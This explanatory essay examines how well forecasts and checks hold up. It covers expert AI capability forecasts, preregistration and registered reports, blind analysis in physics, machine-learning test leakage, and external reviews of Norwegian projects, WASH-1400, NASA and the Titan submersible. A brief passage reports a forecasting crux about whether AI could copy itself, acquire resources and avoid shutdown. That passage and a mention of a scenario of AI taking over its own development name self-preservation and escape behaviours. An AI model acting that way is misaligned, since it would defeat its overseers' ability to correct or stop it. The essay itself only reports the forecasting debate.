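LEAP's medians have also been too low on several other measures of ability:

| Question | Median expert forecast | Position since |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
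| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026, before the survey closed |

The programming result, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, is less impressive than it looks because the test had 15 problems and the model had solved five, as a reader pointed out. The last row, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses METR's "time horizon", which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours at 50% success. A model's horizon at 80% success is much shorter, so 27 hours cannot be compared with the panel's 3.4.

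This list is not enough to conclude that the panel is always too cautious, because the forecasts that outsiders can check early are mostly underestimates. If AI passes in 2026 a level that experts expected for 2030, their forecast is already known to be too low, but if AI is heading for a lower level, nobody can be sure until 2030. The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey are fairer tests in this respect, because their questions had fixed deadlines that have passed. Forecasters clearly underestimated AI in the tournament, while the underestimate in the survey was smaller and less consistent.

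### When the question measures something else

A score's usefulness depends on the question behind it. LEAP's first report said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers then noticed that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events.

The two numbers can differ a good deal. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and 10% would claim to see it even if it did not. Her answer to LEAP's question should then be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Another expert could reach 26% by thinking that rapid progress is impossible but that 26% of the panel would claim to see it anyway. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, so the answers probably mix the two meanings.

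The institute rewrote the finding to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress was, but anyone can count votes. That makes the forecasts easier to score, but the question doesn't measure how likely the experts think rapid progress is, which is what most readers wanted to know. Critics also objected that respondents had to choose among three scenarios and that even the "slow" one included household robots that load dishwashers. The institute replied that respondents only had to pick the nearest match. It added that the report's main findings rested on many other questions, and the forecasts about mathematics and programming do not depend on this one.

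Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project, separately objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a later LEAP blog post made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI than the full report did.

Wording matters most for very small probabilities. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

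### Whether forecasters learned from their scores

LEAP's panellists have revised their views in the direction of the evidence. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

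These changes can't yet be scored as corrections, because nobody will know for years how important AI is in 2040. The same spring survey included one near-term question, on METR's time horizon, and AI had almost reached the median forecast before the survey closed. Even after updating, the panel apparently still underestimated the pace of progress.

Repeated revisions to a forecast in the same direction are a warning sign. A forecaster who expects to raise her estimate next year should raise it today, so a well-calibrated person's revisions should go up about as much as down on average. A few surprises in the same direction can be chance, but a forecaster who is surprised the same way every year has not corrected the cause. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that estimates of when AI will match humans have moved earlier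 across surveys, prediction markets and mathematical models. In one large survey of researchers, the median date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year.

Steinhardt repeated his comparison in 2023 and judged that he and Metaculus users were well calibrated, while the general forecasters on the paid platform he had used were still overconfident and too low. Todd identified two mistakes in his early forecasts. He had placed them halfway between the older, slower trend and the recent, faster one, and he had not realised that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes, but he assessed them himself.

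Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time, with low and high estimates of 15 and 40 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original number, which suggests that her January forecast was better than she thought in March. This comparison is uncertain because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and its time horizons are imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way.

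The forecasters who expected the fastest AI progress have had to correct in the opposite direction, toward slower progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Greenblatt had also seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

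### Whether argument brought opponents together

It can take decades to settle a dispute about long-term risk by scoring forecasts, so participants in the 2022 tournament also tried to persuade each other. For four months, they explained their forecasts to each other, and the institute rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. According to the tournament's report, neither group had changed the other's views much.

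The institute then tried a smaller, more intensive version. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

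Both sides had expected to understand each other better, and to some extent they did. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They differed much more over how quickly such an outcome could happen and how hard it would be for people to respond.

The groups also looked for "cruxes", events in the next few years that would change their minds. The best crux was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to this would be expected to close only a small part of the gap between the groups.

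Waiting until 2100 might not settle the dispute either. The sceptics put the chance of no catastrophe by then at 99.88%, and the worried group put it at 80%. If none happens, someone who began by thinking the two sides equally credible should raise their confidence in the sceptics' view from 50% to about 56%. A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence, but there might be nobody left to use it.

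### Forecasts by AI companies

Leaders of AI companies often predict their own progress but rarely attach a probability, so outsiders cannot calculate a Brier score. They can still check whether the predictions came true on time. Todd thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic in the past 18 months, and that someone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much less favourable, counting one of five settled predictions as correct. The four misses include claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

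The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a miss, while Todd considers it a small error. The ledger also collects the "loudest" predictions, including one about radiologists made before the current companies' boom, so its 20% figure is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

No large AI company appears to regularly publish probability forecasts about its own models for outsiders to score. Some of their employees answer LEAP's questions, but as individuals. The companies' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own research are a partial exception, though these describe the present rather than the future. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and say the field still has too few resolved forecasts to measure its calibration.

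Independent forecasts are becoming cheap. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, which used to take a team of superforecasters weeks and thousands of dollars. It is less clear how well these systems handle conditional questions, such as how the chance of an accident would change if a company delayed a release. Outside forecasters, whether human or AI, also lack the internal test results available to a company's staff, so the most informative comparison would be between an outsider's probabilities and the company's, on the same questions and with the same deadline.

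## Fixing the test before the result is known

Forecasting tournaments fix the question, the deadline and the standard of success before anyone knows the answer. Researchers who test their own ideas often leave these open, so after seeing the data they can still decide which outcome matters most, which participants to exclude, how to analyse the data and whether to collect more. Each decision may be sincere, but people who look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them will tend to confirm what they already believed.

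Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers compare treated and untreated patients on twenty independent measures. They call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The probability that none of the twenty differences is significant is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the probability of at least one false positive is about 64%. If the researchers report only the measure that showed a significant difference, readers will think the risk of a false positive was 5%.

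Less obvious choices also raise the risk of a false positive. If researchers see which direction the data favour and then test only for an effect in that direction, the risk doubles to 10%. If they check the data at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as the result is significant, it rises to about 14%.

The remedy is to make these choices before the result can influence them. Many researchers now preregister their studies by posting a dated plan before they collect data. AI companies apply the same idea when they define capability thresholds in advance.

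### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine adopted registration early. A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers must name a trial's primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

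Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to pick an outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials could have reported a success, not far below the earlier rate. However, the early trials had no registered plans to compare with their papers, so nobody can tell how many of their investigators picked outcomes this way.

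Other changes around 2000 could have produced the same drop, though Kaplan and Irvin rule out some of them. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with another effective treatment instead of a placebo. Unpublished failures are also an unlikely explanation, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the drop.

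The trials also measured different things. Over half of the early ones judged success by measures such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which may be easier to improve than survival, compared with only four of the later ones. But leaving those trials out makes little difference. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of the 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

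Deaths could provide a further check, because investigators can hardly redefine them. If trials had also become much less likely to show a reduction in deaths, the more likely cause would be better care or weaker treatments. Five early trials and at most one later trial found a significant reduction in deaths, but chance could explain that difference.

The 8% success rate is also low compared with other large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024), 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Smaller trials published earlier had more favourable results on average than the very large trials, while smaller trials published later agreed with them. This suggests that a very large trial can correct a field's expectations, although later researchers may also have tested the treatments under different conditions.

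Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials in other areas of medicine give mixed results. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) cites one that found no difference in outcomes and others that found larger reported effects in unregistered trials. It also cites evidence that in about a third of registered trials, the published primary outcome differs from the registered one.

### Journals that decide before the results exist

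A registered report gives researchers less room to change course. *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) explains that reviewers assess the question and method before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the article whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the agreed method. They can add analyses later but must label them as unplanned. The promise removes the journal's preference for positive results and the researchers' reason to hunt for them. The neuroscience journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

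*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers chosen at random. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, such as a disputed finding they want to retest, because the journal will publish a failure. Riskier hypotheses would lower the 44% even if the format did nothing to reduce bias. They cannot explain the 96%, as a short calculation shows. The share of positive results should be

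t · w + (1 − t) · 0.05

where t is the share of hypotheses that are true and w is the chance that a study detects a true effect. Researchers commonly aim for a w of 80%. At that level, even psychologists who were never wrong would find support only 80% of the time. A rate of 44% is what to expect if about half of the hypotheses are true.

In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor*, reviewers rated registered reports as more rigorous than comparable papers and about as novel, which is some evidence against the concern that fixing the plan discourages original work. However, the center promotes the format, and its study did not randomly assign researchers to a format.

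Newer comparisons have mostly found smaller gaps. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) matched ten registered reports in sport and exercise science with 59 ordinary articles. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) checked 2,006 sports science articles published in 2024, a tenth of which were preregistered in some form. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology* (Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues) left out registered reports and paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies without a public plan.

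Since 2012, a registry at the University of Edinburgh has accepted plans for experiments in parapsychology, the search for psychic abilities. Its administrators review plans for confirmatory studies, ask for changes to nearly all of them, and post the final versions permanently. Wiseman and Watt compared the results of registered experiments with those of unregistered experiments in the same journals.

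| Field and kind of plan | Supported, with a plan | Supported, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, registered reports (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% of 71 | 96% of 152 |
| Sport science, registered reports (Tsai and colleagues) | 54% of 41 | 79% of 162 |
| Parapsychology, reviewed registry (Wiseman and Watt) | 16% of 100 | 47% of 204 |
| Sports science, any preregistration (Bennett and colleagues) | 46% of 134 | 57% of 1,072 |
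| Psychology, plans without journal review (van den Akker and colleagues) | about 68% | about 68% |

Some studies counted one hypothesis per paper and others counted all of them, so only the gap within each row is meaningful. The gaps are largest where somebody reviewed the plan in advance. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce bias only if they involve scrutiny and openness. But there are only five comparisons, and none assigned researchers to a method at random. People who submit their plans for review may already be more careful or more sceptical than their colleagues.

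Parapsychology is useful here because most scientists think there is nothing to find. If they are right, every positive result is false, and about 5% of unbiased tests should be positive. The unregistered experiments were far above that rate and the registered ones were much closer to it. Of the cases in the table, this comes closest to measuring a correction. Yet 16 positives in 100 registered experiments is still too many to be plausibly due to chance. Some experiments may have had other flaws, such as poor randomisation, and researchers had posted results for only 38 of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry.

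### Plans that nobody checks

Many researchers who preregister a study do not keep to the plan. Bennett and colleagues found that 93 (69%) of the 134 preregistered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis had a different hypothesis in the original plan, or none at all. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published papers on the brain's electrical activity fully followed their plans.

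A change of plan is not necessarily a sign of bias. Bennett and colleagues combined two groups of journals, contrary to their plan, because one group had published fewer articles than expected. They disclosed the change and also published the planned analysis, so readers can see whether the change affected the result. When researchers don't disclose a change, readers are left thinking that the test was stricter than it was.

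Even unreviewed plans may have some benefit. The preregistered studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined had 960 participants on average, compared with 537 in the studies that weren't preregistered. Larger samples make estimates more precise, but researchers who plan larger studies may also be more inclined to preregister them.

Researchers have to repeat studies to find out whether a field has become more accurate, because a lower rate of positive results does not show this by itself. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and about half replicated. Most of those papers predate the wide use of preregistration, so the figure is a baseline for judging the reforms. If the reforms work, newer claims should replicate more often when other teams test them. Psychologists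 have bet on the results of such replications in prediction markets.

### The reformers' retracted paper

In 2023 a group that included prominent reformers seemed to have shown that rigorous methods make new findings replicate. Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that several laboratories had discovered 16 new effects in social and behavioural science and retested each four times, with about 120,000 participants in total. According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), 86% of the replications succeeded, and the group credited large samples, preregistration and openness.

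The study had no comparison group. Laboratories that choose large, obvious effects will replicate most of them with or without preregistration, so the 86% could reflect the choice of effects. Jessica Hullman (2023) notes in *Of course it's preregistered, just give me a sec* that critics also found three differences between the paper's measure of replicability and earlier ones, which made its rate hard to compare with earlier rates.

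The critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, then compared the paper with the project's original plan. Their *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024) explains that the project set out to test a "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon makes it weaker. The results did not support this idea, and Protzko and colleagues put most of them in a supplement. The published article was about replicability instead, and it stated that the analyses were preregistered, but the replicability analyses were not.

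The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months, citing the false statements about preregistration and the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". A co-author, the executive director of the Center for Open Science, had long warned other researchers against presenting unplanned findings as planned ones. Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, writes that before publication two reviewers had objected to missing details about the pilot studies. She reviewed the paper for the investigation and thought retraction was clearly right.

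The retraction removes a piece of evidence for preregistration but adds none against it. Protzko and colleagues may have been sincere, but believing in preregistration did not protect them from the error that preregistration is supposed to prevent. Their public plan let outsiders discover that the question had changed, although the journal had accepted the paper when the plan was already available.

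### Hiding the answer from physicists

Particle physicists can avoid steering toward an expected answer by using blind analysis, in which they hide the result until they have fixed the method. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, show how small biases can add up to an apparent discovery. Physicists use rules called cuts to decide which recorded events to keep. Suppose an experiment records 2,500 background events in the region where a new particle might appear, and applies ten cuts that should each keep 90% of them. About 872 events should remain. If the physicists choose the cuts while watching the result, and each cut keeps 1% more events than it should, about 963 will remain. Chance would produce an excess that large about once in 1,000 experiments. Klein and Roodman add that biasing ten cuts by that much would be difficult in practice.

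In their view, a more common bias arises when a physicist who gets a surprising value looks for mistakes and corrects them only until the value agrees with earlier work. This may be why several laboratories agreed on the wrong speed of light in the 1930s. Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in newer measurements of four other quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. The measurements were closer to the averages published before them than to the more accurate modern values. A standard measure of misfit, which should have been about 83 if the stated errors were right, was 131 against the earlier averages and 250 against the modern values. But experiments that share a faulty technique would produce the same pattern even if nobody was biased.

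The way to hide an answer depends on the experiment. When Frank Dunnington measured a property of the electron in 1932, his apparatus needed an angle of about 340 degrees. He asked his machinist to build it close to that without telling him the exact angle, so he couldn't calculate the result until he had finished everything else. Physicists can now have a computer add a secret number to the result and remove it at the end. When searching for a new particle, they can hide the events in the region where it might appear and use other data to choose their selection criteria. Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts* reports that physicists searching for the Higgs boson hid the relevant region when they began to analyse new data, because they had seen hints of a particle in data collected up to the end of 2011.

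Blind analysis prevents physicists' expectations from influencing a result, but it doesn't correct for a miscalibrated instrument. Blinding can also delay the discovery of something unexpected. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare particle decay. An earlier experiment had suggested that it happened less than once in a million times, so the team concentrated on removing background events. Then they heard that a rival experiment had seen it about once in 10,000 times. The signal had been in the team's own data from the first day. Leaving a sample of the data open to inspection would reveal an effect that large.

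Klein and Roodman call the evidence that bias affected past measurements circumstantial, so it is hard to say how much error blind analysis has prevented. Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often later values of physical constants fell outside the ranges given by older measurements. Researchers could test the effect of blind analysis by making the same count for blind and open experiments.

### Test sets and leaks in machine learning

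Machine learning researchers train a model on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest, called the held-out test set. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on new ones.

This protection weakens when researchers use the same test set repeatedly. Suppose a team tests 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on the same 1,000 questions. If the models' errors are independent, the best one will score about 73.6% by luck. A team that reports only that score makes the same mistake as the researchers with twenty measures. A whole field can make it too when many groups compete on one test and publish only their improvements.

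One check is to build a new test the same way as the old one and see whether scores fall. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old photographs also did best on the new ones, and their lead had grown. If years of competition had merely fitted the models to the old test, that lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were probably a little harder.

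In 2024 a team led by researchers at Scale AI, a data company, wrote new arithmetic problems to match a popular school-level test for language models. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models' scores hardly changed, so old scores can be inflated for some models and accurate for others.

Scientists in other fields who use machine learning often fail to keep the test data separate, so information about the answers reaches the model. This error is called data leakage. The model might have access to a variable that is nearly the same as the outcome, or the same patient might appear in both the training and test data. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their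 website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 papers in 30 fields. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, one cancer paper in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

The list doesn't measure how common leakage is, because it includes only reviews that found a problem. The rate also varies widely among those reviews, from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to all 17 papers in a review of satellite imagery.

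Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex models were much better at this than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leaks. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

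No reader could have found these errors from the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want researchers to complete a "model info sheet" explaining why each known kind of leakage cannot have affected their results. They say the sheets would have exposed the leaks in all four papers, but they made that judgement after finding the leaks themselves. Even a carefully completed sheet is reliable only if others can rerun the code.

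## External review of engineering and research

Rerunning another team's code is a simple form of external review, the assessment of a project or claim by people who do not answer to those who made it. Reviewers can be independent in some ways and dependent in others. Five questions help to tell how independent they are:

1. Who chooses the reviewers?
2. Who pays them?
3. What may they see?
4. Can they publish what they find?
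5. Must anyone act on it?

An outside consultant has very little independence if the company that hired them withholds its test data and keeps their report secret. Even independent reviewers can share the insiders' mistaken assumptions, or a sponsor may have picked them for their views, as happened with Team B.

### Norway's compulsory check on public projects

In 2000, after a wave of cost overruns in the 1990s, Norway began requiring outside consultants to check the cost estimate of every large public project before Parliament votes on the money. In 2005 it added an earlier review, before the Cabinet decides which kind of project to plan. According to the Concept Research Programme, a Norwegian group that studies the scheme, the Ministry of Finance has a standing agreement with seven groups of consultants, so a road agency, for example, cannot choose a sympathetic reviewer from outside.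 The government pays the consultants, and most of their reports are public. They only give advice, and Parliament sets the budget.

SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, reports that 80% of reviewed projects stayed within the budget Parliament had approved. A later study of 96 projects, *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, found that about 25% overran. Parliament normally approves a budget that the estimators think has an 85% chance of being enough, so about 15% of projects should overrun. If each of the 96 projects had independently had a 15% risk of overrunning, the chance of 24 or more overruns would have been under 1%. The estimates were still somewhat overconfident, but the gap of about 10 percentage points is smaller than the 17-point gap in Park's sample of American transport budgets.

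The most direct evidence that outsiders help comes from Norwegian road projects. In *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) found that external consultants estimated costs more accurately than the road authorities did. They also report very large overruns on smaller projects, which are exempt from the review, and recommend similar checks for them. These overruns are weaker evidence than the estimates, because small projects may overrun more for other reasons.

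A budget with an 85% chance of being enough is also generous, which alone reduces overruns, as with the British uplifts. The success rate also covers only the last stage of planning. The Concept Research Programme (2016) listed rising costs between the two reviews as a remaining problem. If the Cabinet chooses a tunnel expected to cost 5 billion kroner, but Parliament later approves 8 billion and the tunnel costs that much, it counts as on budget, even though the Cabinet relied on an estimate that was far too low.

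### The reactor study and the Lewis committee

WASH-1400, the first full risk study of US reactors, predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of operation. More than 50 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the study in 1975 and claimed in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

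In 1977, Congressman Morris Udall complained that the WASH-1400 study gave a misleading impression of certainty, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the NRC. He wanted an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study.

The NRC chose the panel's members, but it included past critics and defenders of the study as well as people who had not been involved in it. The NRC's staff cooperated fully, and Lewis wrote that the commissioners never tried to influence the panel. The panel published its report, though the NRC did not have to accept it. The panel was not fully independent, because one member, Robert Budnitz, became deputy director of the NRC's research office a month before the report came out.

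Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were "certain" that its range of uncertainty was too narrow. They judged the estimate to be overprecise without claiming that it was optimistic.

Lewis and colleagues had no meltdown at a commercial reactor to compare with the estimate, so they looked at how Rasmussen's team had reached its numbers. During a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the last four pressure relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. Rasmussen's team treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves could have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same method would give a car that had just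 driven 250 miles on a full tank about a 15% chance of driving 500 miles on the next one.

Failures with a common cause were a more important problem. If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the risk is one in a million. Adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all three makes the risk about a hundred times higher. The panel was not convinced that WASH-1400 had found all the important failures of this kind.

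The study had already gone through peer review, and the NRC had received more than 1,800 pages of comments. One reviewer told the panel that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version. Other reviewers could not follow the calculations through a report nearly a foot thick. Many of the people most competent to review it worked for the reactor industry, and the panel thought this must have inhibited them somewhat. Even with this much outside comment, the NRC's staff could deflect valid criticism without fixing the problem.

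The Lewis report had more effect. On 18 January 1979, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of WASH-1400's executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It told its staff to send the Lewis report to every known recipient of WASH-1400 and to include it with any copies of the study they distributed in future.

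Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began with a small loss of cooling water, which the operators made worse because they misunderstood their instruments. Although its summary had reassured the public, WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, and Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for giving them too little priority.

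It is hard to show that the panel made anyone's estimates more accurate. An electric industry institute replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's figures were most likely too pessimistic and, at worst, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Meltdowns worldwide later occurred at about four times the predicted rate. Budnitz himself said decades later that the study's accident frequencies had been "more or less right", which is compatible with the panel's finding that the ranges were too narrow. The panel had good reasons for lowering the NRC's confidence, but there have been too few meltdowns to test either the original ranges or wider ones.

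### NASA's checks after Columbia

During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, in 2003, engineers asked for pictures of its damaged wing, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigators found that the shuttle programme funded the NASA safety staff who were supposed to check it. They recommended a separate technical authority that would control safety requirements and exceptions to them, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule.

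NASA set up an engineering centre to run independent tests. The agency later gave senior engineers and safety officials outside each programme the power to object to its decisions and appeal disputes to the head of the agency. These reviewers have good access and do not depend on the programme's budget, but they still work for NASA. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which is outside the agency, has overseen NASA's crewed spacecraft since before the shuttle flew. It publishes its findings but can only advise.

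The shuttle flew 22 more times without another loss, though a run that long would have had a 64% chance of happening even if the risk of loss were 1 in 50 per flight.

Boeing's Starliner capsule was a harder test of the checks. It launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024 for a mission of 8 to 14 days, despite thruster failures on an uncrewed test in 2022. More thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station. That August, NASA decided to bring the capsule home empty, although Boeing maintained that it was safe for the crew. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after about nine months in space.

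Space and Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation* says that a team appointed in 2025 to investigate the flight finished its report that November. NASA published the report in February 2026 and classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", the same category as the two shuttle disasters. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), the investigators blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. The abstract of a Bloomberg article by Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar (2026) mentions 61 recommendations and a ban on crewed Starliner flights until NASA and Boeing resolve all the technical problems.

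More than twenty years after Columbia, the checks therefore failed to stop a launch that NASA now considers a serious failure of oversight. But after the launch, NASA overruled a confident contractor, at considerable cost and embarrassment. It had not done so in 1986, when its own managers wanted to fly. The empty capsule landed safely, but that does not show that NASA was too cautious.

The investigators also had the benefit of hindsight. A fair test of the checks would also include the launches they delayed or changed, and how often the objections were justified.

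### Titan and the refusal of review

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called Titan. Owners of such vessels usually hire a classification society, a private body that checks the design and construction against published rules. The owner chooses and pays the society, but the society sees the engineering data and can refuse a certificate. Titan dived in international waters, and OceanGate never had it certified.

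In 2018 OceanGate fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he reported safety problems. That year, more than three dozen people in the industry signed a letter urging the company to accept an outside review. In 2019 OceanGate argued publicly that bringing outsiders up to date on each new idea would slow innovation, and that most accidents come from operators' mistakes rather than faulty vessels. Rules do tend to lag behind new designs, but a company also has the least experience to justify its confidence when a design is new. The safety record of certified vessels could not show that an uncertified one with a new kind of hull was safe.

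The Titan submersible imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board, including its pilot, OceanGate chief executive Stockton Rush. Rush presumably believed the vessel was safe, so this looks like sincere overconfidence rather than strategic misrepresentation.

The US Coast Guard's investigators concluded in 2025 that the deaths aboard the Titan submersible were preventable. WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO* reports that they found OceanGate's CEO, Stockton Rush, had ignored safety warnings. The Jerusalem Post adds that Titan repeatedly went down to about 3,800 metres with a window rated for 650. The part that failed was the carbon-fibre hull. After a loud bang on a dive in 2022, OceanGate's own sensors recorded a change in how the hull responded to pressure, but the company kept diving.

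The submersible Titan had reached the wreck of the Titanic about a dozen times before the accident. Those dives were even weaker evidence of safety than the space shuttle's successful returns, because each dive could weaken the hull. An outside reviewer might also have missed the danger, but would probably have asked for tests of how many dives the hull could survive. The Coast Guard could publish findings and recommend new rules only after the accident.

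### AstraZeneca's reviews of its own drugs

One of the largest reported improvements came from a mostly internal review at the British-Swedish drug company AstraZeneca. Between 2005 and 2010, only 4% of the company's drug candidates made it from selection for development through the final phase of human trials. Its scientists studied why projects had failed and found that managers had rewarded teams for how many candidates they moved forward, so a team could meet its target by advancing a drug it had reason to doubt.

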